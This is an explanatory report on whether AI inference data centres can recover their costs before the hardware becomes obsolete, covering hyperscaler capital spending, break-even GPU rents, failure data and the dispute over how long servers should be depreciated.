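# Can AI inference data centres earn back their cost before the hardware is obsolete?

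## What is being built, and what would it mean for it to pay back?

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. Most of the work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the arithmetic of these models far faster than ordinary processors. Google, Amazon and others design their own chips for the same purpose. This report uses "GPU" for all of them because their economics are similar.

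Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, such as a question to a chatbot or an instruction to write code. Customers pay for it by subscription or by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion. Much of that is for AI. About two thirds of the cost of a typical AI site goes on equipment that its owners plan to use for only about six years. They therefore have to earn most of their money back in that time, and it is not obvious that they will.

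### Inside the building

GPUs work in groups because large models need more memory and speed than one chip has. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a current design, puts 72 GPUs in a rack that draws about 142 kilowatts, while a rack of traditional servers often drew 5 to 10. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), gives these figures and applies them to a 200-megawatt campus. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the power. The remaining 167 megawatts can run some 1,170 racks, or about 84,000 GPUs. The whole site uses as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households.

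Air cannot cool racks this dense fast enough, so operators increasingly pipe liquid directly to the chips. The racks are so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors of older data centres, Fortune (2026) reported, and the need for constant power pushes developers to build near power plants.

Before a model can answer users, its developer has to train it, adjusting its parameters through an enormous amount of computation on a body of data. Training doesn't require instant responses, so it can be done wherever power is cheap and plentiful. Inference often has to produce answers at once, which favours sites closer to cities and network hubs, as Van Nieuwerburgh noted in a March draft of the same paper. But the same chips can often do both jobs, and companies rarely report the two separately, so it is hard to tell how much of any company's spending is for inference.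 The split matters for payback because training brings in no money from users by itself. A developer that spends half its computing budget on training has to recover that half, too, from what it charges for answers.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

A user pays a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer rents computing power from a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and internet companies) or a neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out GPUs). That company buys chips from Nvidia or another supplier, pays for electricity, and may lease the building from a separate owner.

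Some of these companies can profit while others lose money, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user pays a developer $1.00, and the developer, which also has to serve free users and train models, pays a cloud company $1.20. The developer's investors cover its 20-cent loss. The cloud company pays 15 cents to the building's owner and 15 cents for power and staff, which leaves 90 cents towards the GPUs. If the GPUs cost it $1.00 for that amount of work, it loses 10 cents. The building's owner may still profit from the rent, and the chip maker keeps its profit whatever happens later because it was paid its $1.00 up front. High profits at a chip maker are therefore poor evidence that its customers will earn their money back. A cloud company's revenue can also, for a time, exceed what users pay, as long as investors keep funding the developers.

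Real chains can be longer. At a New Jersey site tracked by the research group Epoch AI, a company called DataOne builds the data centre, the neocloud Nebius runs Nvidia GPUs in it, and Microsoft rents them. OpenAI uses a campus in Abilene, Texas, through two intermediaries, the developer Crusoe and the cloud company Oracle. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that planners first expected to finish the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site in March 2026, but full power may now come only in mid-2027, and a large expansion fell through. Such a delay can cost one company in the chain a year of income when another has already been paid.

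Developers go through the big cloud companies partly to benefit from their credit. In March, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that they were "effectively renting their balance sheet strength and creditworthiness" from these companies. Alphabet, by contrast, occupies nearly the whole chain. It designs chips, runs data centres, develops models and sells them to users, and outsiders cannot see what one part of the company would charge another. Meta also runs its own AI, Muse. In October, in remarks quoted by Fitzgerald, it told investors that Muse is "very compute-intensive to run" and that a more than tenfold gain in cost efficiency over the next year should let it turn a profit once its revenue has grown.

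### What a campus costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, or about $41 billion per gigawatt. The lifetimes in the first two rows below are Alphabet's figures for its own equipment and data centres. The lifetime for the power connection is a general figure for substations and transmission lines.

| Part | 200 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | Share of cost | Expected life |
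|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion | 68% | About 6 years |
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | 27% | 7 to 40 years |
| Power connection | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 5% | Decades |

GPU servers, including the memory attached to the chips, account for 70% of spending on IT equipment, and the network that connects them accounts for 15%, according to slides from Columbia Business School. The rest goes on storage, ordinary processors, racks and assembly. A GPU alone cost $25,000 to $40,000 in January 2026, according to Fortune, but dividing the $8.2 billion by the campus's 84,000 GPUs gives roughly $97,000 per installed GPU, including its share of everything else in that total.

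Because the IT equipment has a shorter life than the rest of the data centre, it makes up a larger share of the yearly cost than of the purchase price. If the owner spreads the cost of the equipment evenly over six years and the cost of everything else over 20, the equipment costs about $930 million a year, nearly nine tenths of the total, and the building and power connection together cost about $130 million. A building that still stands in 2046 has some value to its owner, but not enough to make up for chips that failed to earn back their cost.

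Other estimates vary widely. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* gives $36 billion per gigawatt from analysts at Bernstein and $60 billion to $80 billion from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Epoch AI puts the New Jersey site at $1.9 billion for 50 megawatts of computing power, or $38 million per megawatt, while Van Nieuwerburgh's campus comes to about $49 million on the same basis. Some of the spread probably reflects different chip generations and different choices about what to count. If Huang is right, each gigawatt must bring in 1.5 to 2 times as much as the $41 billion figure implies. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus is also built for training. An inference site can use the same racks, though its network and location may differ, so the campus's cost is a reasonable but imperfect guide.

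### How much companies are spending

Five companies account for most of the investment in the United States. They spent $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, according to company filings compiled in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The table compares the 2025 figures with the companies' latest plans for 2026, which Fitzgerald collected at the end of October, and with Wachter and Wachter's estimates for 2027. Oracle's 2026 figure is the forecast in Wachter and Wachter's June paper.

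| Company | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 plan ($ billion) | 2027 estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

No company had given formal guidance on its 2027 spending when Wachter and Wachter wrote. In October Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expected its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

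Published totals vary because their compilers count different things. In July, the financial data firm FactSet reached a total of nearly $800 billion for 2026 by including finance leases and customers' prepayments, EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reported. Microsoft and Oracle have financial years that end mid-year, which makes the comparison with 2025 less exact. When a hyperscaler buys computing from a neocloud, it usually books the payment as an operating expense, so the neocloud's own investment is additional to the hyperscaler's. Wachter and Wachter put this additional investment at about $38 billion in 2025 for four neoclouds and Elon Musk's company xAI.

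Not all of this money is for AI, either. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026. But the mix of assets resembles that of the 200-megawatt campus. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical investment that quarter into servers and networking, close to the two thirds in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. Microsoft spent about three quarters of its $45.2 billion on short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

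### Four meanings of "paying back"

People who disagree about whether AI data centres pay off are sometimes applying different tests. Take a hypothetical GPU cluster that costs $6 billion, a little more than the IT equipment in the 200-megawatt campus. It works for six years and is then worth nothing. Power, staff, repairs and building rent cost $500 million a year.

The lowest standard is covering operating costs. If the cluster brings in more than the $500 million a year it costs to run, its owner is better off running it than switching it off, because the $6 billion is already spent. A data centre can therefore be in constant use and still not earn back what it cost to build.

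An accounting profit requires more revenue. Accountants spread the $6 billion over the cluster's expected life as depreciation, here $1 billion a year, so the owner reports a profit before interest and tax only if annual revenue exceeds $1.5 billion. That threshold depends on how long the accountants expect the GPUs to last. Suppose annual revenue is $1.7 billion, but the GPUs stop generating revenue after four years. The owner will have reported a profit of $200 million in each of those years and will then have to write off the remaining $2 billion.

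A company can report a profit while spending more cash than it brings in. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet earned a profit of $26.2 billion, but its free cash flow, the cash from its operations less its capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) attributes much of the gap to timing. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against that quarter's profit. Inventory, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items absorbed another $17.4 billion of cash. Neither figure shows whether the data centres will earn back their cost, because the profit comes largely from search and advertising, and the cash outflow pays for equipment that has barely begun to earn.

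To earn back the cluster's cost, its owner must collect at least $6 billion after operating costs over the cluster's life. With revenue of $1.7 billion a year for six years, the owner collects $7.2 billion after those costs, which is $1.2 billion more than it needs. If the income stops after four years, it collects only $4.8 billion and falls $1.2 billion short.

Even the owner that comes out ahead may have made a poor investment. Its lenders and shareholders could have put their $6 billion into something else of similar risk, and the yearly return they require for not doing so is the cost of capital. To take account of it, investors convert future income into present value, the sum today that would grow into that income at the required return. At 10% a year:

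- $100 due in one year is worth $100 ÷ 1.10 = $90.91 today.
- $100 due in six years is worth $100 ÷ 1.10⁶ = $56.45 today.

The cluster earns $1.2 billion a year after operating costs. Discounted at 10% a year, the first year's income is worth $1.09 billion today and the sixth year's $0.68 billion. All six years together are worth $5.23 billion, about $770 million less than the cluster cost. To earn a 10% return, the owner needs about $1.88 billion of revenue every year, a quarter more than the $1.5 billion at which the cluster starts to make an accounting profit.

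Economists state the same condition for a single year. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies invest until the expected yearly return on one more dollar of capital equals *r* + *δ*, where *r* is the return investors require and *δ* is the share of the capital's value lost that year. For the cluster, *r* is 10% and *δ* is one sixth, so it must earn nearly 27% of the capital invested, or $1.6 billion, after operating costs in the first year. The required amount then falls each year because the owner has less capital left in the machines.

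Wachter and Wachter also work backwards from projected spending. They assume that companies expect their last dollar of investment to just earn its cost of capital, and calculate that the spending projected through 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of roughly 2.7. This is an estimate of what the companies must believe if they are investing for an ordinary return, and they could be mistaken. They may also have another motive. Van Nieuwerburgh cites recent work on the AI race which finds that competition for future profits can produce exceptionally large investment even when the outcome is very uncertain.

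## How much must a GPU earn per hour to recover its cost?

A GPU's break-even rent is the hourly price at which its lifetime income just covers its purchase price, its running costs and the return its investors require. For the 200-megawatt campus, this is about $2.60 an hour if the owner sells every hour for five years at a constant price. It is closer to $4 if some hours go unsold and more of the running costs are included.

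### The formula

Let *K* be the purchase cost, *n* the number of years the GPU earns, *r* the yearly return investors require, and *A* the amount the GPU must bring in each year after operating costs. The owner breaks even when the present value of that income equals the purchase cost:

*K* = *A* ÷ (1 + *r*) + *A* ÷ (1 + *r*)² + … + *A* ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ

Adding up the series and solving for *A* gives the annuity formula, which banks also use to set the payments on a fixed-rate loan:

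*A* = *K* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

At 10% over five years, the fraction that multiplies *K* is 0.264. The owner of $1,000 of equipment therefore needs $264 a year. Dividing $1,000 by five gives only $200, and the other $64 is the cost of capital. The break-even rent follows:

Break-even rent = (*A* + yearly operating cost) ÷ hours sold in the year

When the chips and the building have different lives, the owner works out a separate *A* for each and adds them.

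The constant $264 a year is a levelled version of the user cost of capital, the required return plus depreciation that Wachter and Wachter use in their model. In the first year, $100 of it is the return on the $1,000 and $164 repays capital. By the fifth year, only $240 of capital is left to repay, so $24 is return and $240 is repayment. Spreading depreciation evenly, as in the earlier cluster example, would require payments that fall from $300 in the first year to $220 in the last, and these are also worth $1,000 today. But in the user cost of capital, depreciation means the machine's actual loss of market value, which in the first year may be far more than a fifth of its price.

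### The campus, one GPU at a time

Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has 200 megawatts of power for 84,240 GPUs, or 2.37 kilowatts per GPU including cooling. That comes to about 20,800 kilowatt-hours per GPU a year. The table's figures are based on an assumed 10% return, a five-year life for the IT equipment, a 20-year life for the building and power connection, and an electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

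| Part | Cost per GPU | Annuity factor | Cost per year | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $66,500 | 0.264 | $17,540 | $2.00 |
| Building and power connection | $30,900 | 0.117 | $3,630 | $0.41 |
| Electricity | | | $1,660 | $0.19 |
| Total | $97,400 | | $22,830 | about $2.60 |

The purchase costs are Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates, and the rest are assumptions. Some are easy to defend. For the power price, Epoch AI gets 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour by weighting industrial prices by where developers are building. Others make the break-even rent too low, especially the assumptions that the owner sells every hour and that the price never falls. But the calculation also leaves out resale value. If the owner could sell the equipment after five years for 15% of its price, the break-even rent would drop by about 19 cents.

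The calculation also leaves out staff, repairs, software, insurance and taxes. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts maintenance, networking and other non-electricity costs at $85,000 a year per 72-GPU rack, or 13 cents per GPU-hour. Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, allows about 27 cents for labour, software and water. Adding 20 cents, a middle figure, raises the break-even rent to about $2.80.

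### How other estimates compare

In Kingsley's model, a one-megawatt installation with 720 GPUs costs $19.14 million a year, or about $3.03 per GPU-hour, assuming an 11% cost of capital and a four-year life. That total matches the assumptions only if the owner recovers all $51.8 million of capital in those four years, including $11 million for a building that should outlast several generations of chips. Spreading the building's cost over 20 years would lower the total to about $2.70 per GPU-hour. Kingsley also lists a 15% residual value, but the yearly capital charge doesn't seem to include it.

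Epoch AI applies the same annuity method to a one-gigawatt site and gets an annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt of computing equipment, compared with $11.5 million for the campus above. Its annuity factor for servers, 0.24, implies a somewhat longer life or a lower required return than the campus estimate assumes. At the campus's power draw per GPU, $8.5 million per megawatt is equivalent to about $1.90 per GPU per hour.

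*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* uses lower costs still, at $3 million for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the generation before the campus's GB300s, and $1.5 million for the rack's share of the site. With the same 10% return and lifespans as above, the break-even rent is about $1.85 per GPU-hour. The paper concludes that such a rack could pay for itself in about a year, but it assumes cloud companies' list prices, which were above $10 per GPU-hour in October 2025. The paper notes that it lacked data on idle time and on discounts for long-term customers.

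Some published hourly costs leave out the cost of capital. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) adds depreciation, power and maintenance to get $0.79 an hour for the A800, an older Nvidia chip. Requiring a 10% return over the paper's three-year hardware life would add about 13 cents. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) also omits the cost of capital. Its $2.60 an hour for Nvidia's H100 is close to the campus figure but doesn't confirm it, because the paper writes off a $350,000 eight-GPU server in only two years. The paper also argues for a rival chip, so a high GPU cost suits its case. With a five-year life and a 10% return, the same server and power bill would come to about $1.45 per GPU-hour.

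For the campus, ignoring the cost of capital would cut the break-even rent from $2.60 to about $1.90.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. It rounds rents to the nearest five cents.

| Input | Base case ($2.60) | Favourable change | Unfavourable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip life | 5 years | 7 years: $2.15 | 3 years: $3.65 |
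| Share of hours sold | 100% | | 85%: $3.05; 70%: $3.70 |
| Required return | 10% | 6%: $2.30 | 15%: $3.00 |
| Price of IT equipment | $66,500 per GPU | 20% lower: $2.20 | 20% higher: $3.00 |
| Price of electricity | 8 cents | 4 cents: $2.50 | 16 cents: $2.80 |
| Other operating costs | None | | 20 cents an hour: $2.80 |

The break-even hourly rent depends most on how long the chip lasts and how many hours are sold. Cutting the chip's earning life by two years adds more than a dollar to the rent, while extending it by two years saves only about 45 cents, because the capital charge rises more steeply as the life gets shorter. Epoch AI's model shows a similar effect, with a gigawatt data centre costing $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

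Electricity matters much less. Data centres use enormous amounts of it and can wait years for a connection, but it costs little compared with the machines. It accounts for 7% of the campus's break-even rent and 3.7% of the cost in Kingsley's model, which assumes a slightly lower power price and racks that use less power. Doubling the power price would cost the owner about as much as leaving 7% of the hours unsold.

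Unsold hours are expensive for the same reason. An idle GPU saves its owner at most 19 cents of electricity an hour, and less in practice because idle chips still draw power, while the capital charge continues. The owner also cannot sell the hour later, as a factory might with unsold goods.

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) models a $285,000 server with eight GPUs, housed in rented space, with a five-year life and a 9.33% cost of capital. Before electricity, each GPU costs about $3.40 per busy hour if the server is busy 50% of the time, $2.40 at 70% and $1.90 at 90%.

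An owner serving the public cannot easily sell 100% of its GPU time. Demand arrives in bursts, and customers expect quick answers even at busy times, so the owner has to keep some GPUs in reserve. Kingsley assumes that GPUs are in use 85% of the time and that the owner holds back 12% of capacity for bursts, which together leave about 75% of GPU time for paying work. Under those assumptions, the campus needs about $3.50 an hour per GPU to recover its cost.

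Owners can reduce both the idle share and the reserve by serving customers whose busy periods differ. In Kingsley's model, sharing the hardware among *m* customers multiplies both by √((1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *m*), where *ρ* is the correlation between any two customers' demand. For eight customers with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 0.62, which raises the share of GPU time doing paid work from 75% to 84% and lowers the campus's break-even rent to about $3.10. Adding more customers soon stops helping, because the factor cannot fall below √*ρ*, or 0.55 here, and sharing achieves little if everyone's demand peaks during the same office hours. Kingsley assumed these percentages rather than measuring them, but sharing still gives a large cloud company with varied customers an advantage over an owner who depends on one kind of user.

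The required return depends on the investor. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses about 6% above inflation for large technology companies that pay from their own cash. That is 8% to 9% in nominal terms if inflation is 2% to 3%. Kingsley's 11% may be more accurate for a smaller company that relies on borrowing. The difference changes the required rent by tens of cents per hour, so a hyperscaler can accept prices at which a neocloud with the same equipment would earn less than its required return.

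Equipment prices are also uncertain because large buyers rarely disclose what they pay. Van Nieuwerburgh uses $4 million per GB300 rack. Kingsley assumes $3.9 million but calls this an estimate that needs a real vendor price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. That total is about a tenth less than the campus costs on the same basis, and would lower the campus's break-even rent to roughly $2.35 per GPU-hour.

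Unfavourable changes compound. If the campus sells 70% of its hours and has other operating costs of 20 cents an hour, it must earn about $4.00 an hour per GPU. If the chips also have a three-year life, it must earn $5.50.

### If rents fall every year

The calculation so far assumes that the owner charges the same rent every year. Rents will probably fall, because each new generation of chips does more work for the same money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues include yearly price declines in their model and warn that future declines may not match past ones. Nvidia's move from releasing a new generation every two years to every year could make prices fall faster.

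Suppose the income falls by a fraction *g* each year. The GPU earns *A*₁ in the first year, *A*₁ × (1 − *g*) in the second, and so on. The present value of each year's income is then (1 − *g*) ÷ (1 + *r*) times that of the year before, and the first-year charge that recovers the purchase cost is

*A*₁ = *K* × (*r* + *g*) ÷ (1 − ((1 − *g*) ÷ (1 + *r*))ⁿ)

When *g* is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary annuity. For a very long-lived machine, the denominator approaches 1 and the charge becomes *K* × (*r* + *g*), which is the user cost of capital with the yearly fall in rent as the depreciation rate. The denominator matters for GPUs because their income stops after a few years.

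If rents fall 30% a year, earning a 10% return over a five-year life requires a first-year equipment charge equal to 44.7% of the equipment's cost (0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.636⁵) = 0.447). With steady rents, the charge was 26.4%. The first-year charge therefore has to be about 70% higher, at $3.39 an hour instead of $2.00.

Building and electricity costs don't fall with the market rent. If the whole rent falls by 30% a year while those costs stay level, the whole starting rent must also be 70% higher than if rent stayed constant. The table gives the starting rents for several rates of decline, again assuming every hour is sold and there are no other operating costs.

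| Yearly fall in rent | Rent needed in year 1 | Rent in year 5 | Share of present value earned in years 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.60 | $2.60 | 46% |
| 10% | $3.10 | $2.05 | 52% |
| 20% | $3.70 | $1.50 | 59% |
| 30% | $4.40 | $1.05 | 66% |
| 40% | $5.20 | $0.65 | 74% |

A GPU that rents for well above $2.60 an hour today may therefore still fail to earn back its cost. If its rent falls by 30% a year, a starting rent of $3.50 is too low. The campus that sells 70% of its hours and has 20 cents of other operating costs would have to start at about $6.80.

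At $1.05 an hour in year five, the GPU still earns far more than its electricity and upkeep cost, so the owner keeps it running. But the first two years largely determine whether the investment was a good one.

### What a late opening costs

Because so much of the value comes early, a delay can hurt the owner more than expensive power. If the campus's GPUs are installed but wait a year for electricity, and newer chips still make them obsolete on the original date, the owner has four years to recover the equipment cost plus a year's return on it. Even if rents don't fall, the break-even rent rises from $2.60 an hour to about $3.30. If rents are falling by 30% a year, the owner loses the first year's rent, which would have supplied about 41% of the present value of the GPUs' lifetime rent. Each idle month loses about $160 million of income at $2.60 an hour, or $270 million at $4.40, and saves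 only about $12 million of electricity.

An owner can avoid much of this loss by waiting to buy the chips until the power is ready. The unfinished site then ties up at most the $2.6 billion for the building and power connection, which costs up to $260 million a year at 10%. Published estimates of the cost of delay differ largely because they treat the chips differently.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) values each GPU-hour lost before a data centre opens at $2.40, a market rent for the H100. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, that is $2.1 billion a year. The paper adds this lost income to the cost of each way of powering a data centre and compares the totals across the United States. Before the lost income is counted, a grid connection is usually the cheapest source of power, but in the model it can take up to five years, while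 an off-grid solar and battery system takes two. With the lost income included, a solar system that supplies direct current is the cheapest option in 85% of locations.

In West Texas, such a system delivers power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the campus's break-even rent would be about $3.05, still less than the $3.30 it needs after its GPUs sit idle for a year. But Newkirk and colleagues probably overstate the cost of waiting, because they value every month of construction as if the owner already had the GPUs and could rent them out elsewhere at a constant price. Few owners would buy chips years before they could plug them in. Newkirk and colleagues also model training sites, but they value a GPU-hour at a rental price that applies to inference as well.

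Phillips-Robins and colleagues get a smaller figure. They estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. In their model, the delay postpones chip purchases as well as income, and later generations of chips earn about as much as earlier ones. The loss is therefore close to the effect of discounting alone. At a 6% discount rate, receiving $10 billion a year late reduces its value by about $570 million. The estimated loss from delay still exceeds the $441 million cost of doubling the site's electricity price for its whole life.

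Their result also depends on the site being very profitable. They assume a GB200 initially rents for $10 an hour and the owner sells 70% of its hours. A site that only just breaks even has no extra profit to postpone, so if the owner hasn't yet bought the chips, a delay costs little more than the return on the money already spent. Even in their model, hourly income matters more than the opening date. A 5% rise in revenue increases the data centre's lifetime value by about 8.5%, which more than makes up for opening a year late.

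## How long does an AI chip keep earning?

A GPU usually becomes unprofitable before it breaks. Failure data suggest that most GPUs could run for well over five years, and the largest cloud companies assume lives of five to six years in their accounts. How long a GPU will earn more than it costs to keep running is harder to predict, because that depends on newer chips, rents and the supply of electricity. To break even, the campus's GPUs need to earn $3.65 an hour over three years, but only $2.15 over seven.

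### Physical life

The most widely quoted failure figures come from Meta's training of a large language model, Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72. At that rate, these two causes would produce about nine interruptions a year for every hundred GPUs. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that people often repeat this as a 9% failure rate, although Meta was counting stopped jobs, and most of the memory faults did not require a new GPU.

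Interruptions are frequent in training because all the GPUs work in step on one model, so a fault in one GPU can force the whole job to restart. The GPU often still works afterwards, since it can handle many memory faults by swapping the damaged row for a spare. One bad server can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later run on 32,000 GPUs in which seven servers caused 37 interruptions through corrupted calculations. That run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 if each server held eight GPUs. Its engineers had become better at isolating faulty GPUs, so interruption rates partly reflect how well a company runs its cluster. Inference providers also lose less from each fault, because each copy of a model usually runs on a small group of GPUs and the other groups keep running.

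Replacements are a better measure of physical life. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a research computing system at NCSA, the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre. The last column of the table shows the paper's counts as yearly rates.

| GPU | Number | Period | Critical errors | Replaced | Yearly replacement rate |
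|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 448 | 895 days | 14,821 | 4 | 0.36% |
| H100 | 608 | 146 days | 1,821 | 2 | 0.82% |

The four A100s no longer started up, and the two H100s had memory faults that the chips could not repair. With only two replacements, the true H100 replacement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's A100s were only about half utilised, and a busy inference provider might wear its chips out faster. The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often as the A100s, mainly because each has 2.4 times as much memory. Later chips have even more memory, so they may fail more often. But even at 3% a year, about 86% of the GPUs would survive five years. Replacing 1% of the GPUs a year at the campus's full equipment cost of $66,500 per GPU would add less than 8 cents an hour to the break-even rent.

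A much larger sample comes from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,756 V100s. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) examined double-bit errors, in which two bits in the same piece of memory flip and the chip can detect the fault but not correct it. Between January 2020 and May 2022, only 112 of the GPUs, or 0.4%, had such an error. The laboratory decommissioned 11 of the 33 GPUs that had more than one. Zeoli cites the 0.4% figure but says it covers five and a half years, more than twice the actual period. The number of these errors per month stayed fairly steady as the chips aged, although GPUs that had worked harder over their lifetimes were more prone to them. The study covers only one type of fault, so the overall failure rate must have been higher.

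None of these studies followed recent GPUs through five years of heavy inference. The best evidence on ageing comes from earlier chips. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s and ran inference on it for a year. They stress-tested the chips first, removed the unsuitable ones and kept 10% more GPUs than they needed in case some failed.

The big cloud companies have also offered old GPUs for a long time. According to Zeoli, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure both retired the K80 about seven years after its launch. Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, after eight years, and Google Cloud retired the P100 in September 2026, after nine. These dates show how long customers could rent each type of GPU, but the companies may have bought some cards years after the launch, and those cards would have had shorter working lives. This may be why Cao and colleagues put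 the typical time from delivery to decommissioning at only about three years, in line with warranties.

According to Zeoli, the common claim that heavily used GPUs last only one to three years comes from a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that the company runs seven- and eight-year-old chips of its own design at full utilisation.

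### Accounting life

Companies choose how long to depreciate their servers and disclose the period in their filings. The table draws on The Stack's *Meta extends server life again*, Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026) and *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned online analysis. *GPU Useful Life* is the source for Alphabet, the neoclouds and Amazon's 2020 change.

| Company | Assumed server life | Changes |
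|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | 3 to 4 years in 2020; 6 years by 2024; back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Extended to 6 years by 2023 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | 4 to 6 years in 2022 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | 4 to 4.5 and then 5 years in 2022; 5.5 years in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | |
| Lambda | 5 years | |
| Nebius | 4 years | |

Oracle has also lengthened its server lives, according to Cooper. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had put the life of its cloud division's chips, servers and networking equipment at five to six years in his latest letter to shareholders.

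Small changes in these useful lives can greatly affect profit. Meta's move to five and a half years cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. In the same reporting season, Amazon shortened the life of some of its equipment because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. It also took a charge of about $920 million, mostly accelerated depreciation, on equipment it had decided to retire early.

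### The dispute over $176 billion

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American mortgage market before the 2008 crash, thinks these lives are too long. In late 2025 he accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

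By a rough calculation, Burry's $176 billion figure is right if the equipment lasts about four and a half years. This assumes that the five largest American spenders put two thirds of their actual and projected investment for 2025 to 2027 into short-lived equipment and depreciate it over six years. On the same assumptions, they will understate depreciation from 2026 to 2028 by about $106 billion if the equipment lasts five years, and by about $265 billion if it lasts four. Burry made his estimate before the companies raised their spending plans, so he probably assumed a shorter life, but at current spending his total no longer depends on an extreme assumption.

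Cooper doesn't find the companies' estimates unreasonable and makes three replies. One is that, in accounting, an asset's useful life is how long a particular company expects to use it. A company that rents GPUs to customers who want the newest model may replace them sooner than one that runs its own advertising system on them. Different useful lives for the same chip therefore don't prove that either company is wrong.

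Another reply is that companies depreciate an asset's cost minus its residual value, which is the amount they expect to sell it for. Suppose one company keeps a $100 server for six years and expects to get nothing for it at the end. It charges $16.67 a year in depreciation. A second company plans to sell the same server for $40 after three years, so it charges $20 a year. Without the resale value, it would charge $33.33. The second company assumes half the useful life, but its annual charge is only 20% higher. That charge is accurate only if the server sells for $40, and owners might get less than they expected if many of them replaced their GPUs at the same time.

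Cooper also argues that overstated lives correct themselves. If the first company decides after two years that its server will last only four in total, it must spread the remaining $66.67 over the next two years, which doubles its yearly charge to $33.33. Managers would have to explain that increase to investors, so they have a reason to set realistic lives from the start. But the company doesn't restate its earlier profits, so investors may already have paid too much for its shares. And if it buys more equipment each year, low charges on the new equipment can outweigh the correction on the old.

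These replies weaken the accusation of fraud, but they don't show that six years is the right life. Cooper himself thinks early depreciation may be too low for a different reason. American accounting rules, unlike international ones, don't require companies to depreciate each major part of an asset separately. Suppose GPUs make up $70 of a $100 system and last four years, while the other $30 lasts eight. Depreciating the two parts separately gives a charge of $21.25 in each of the first four years. Depreciating the whole system over its average life of 5.2 years gives only $19.23 a year.

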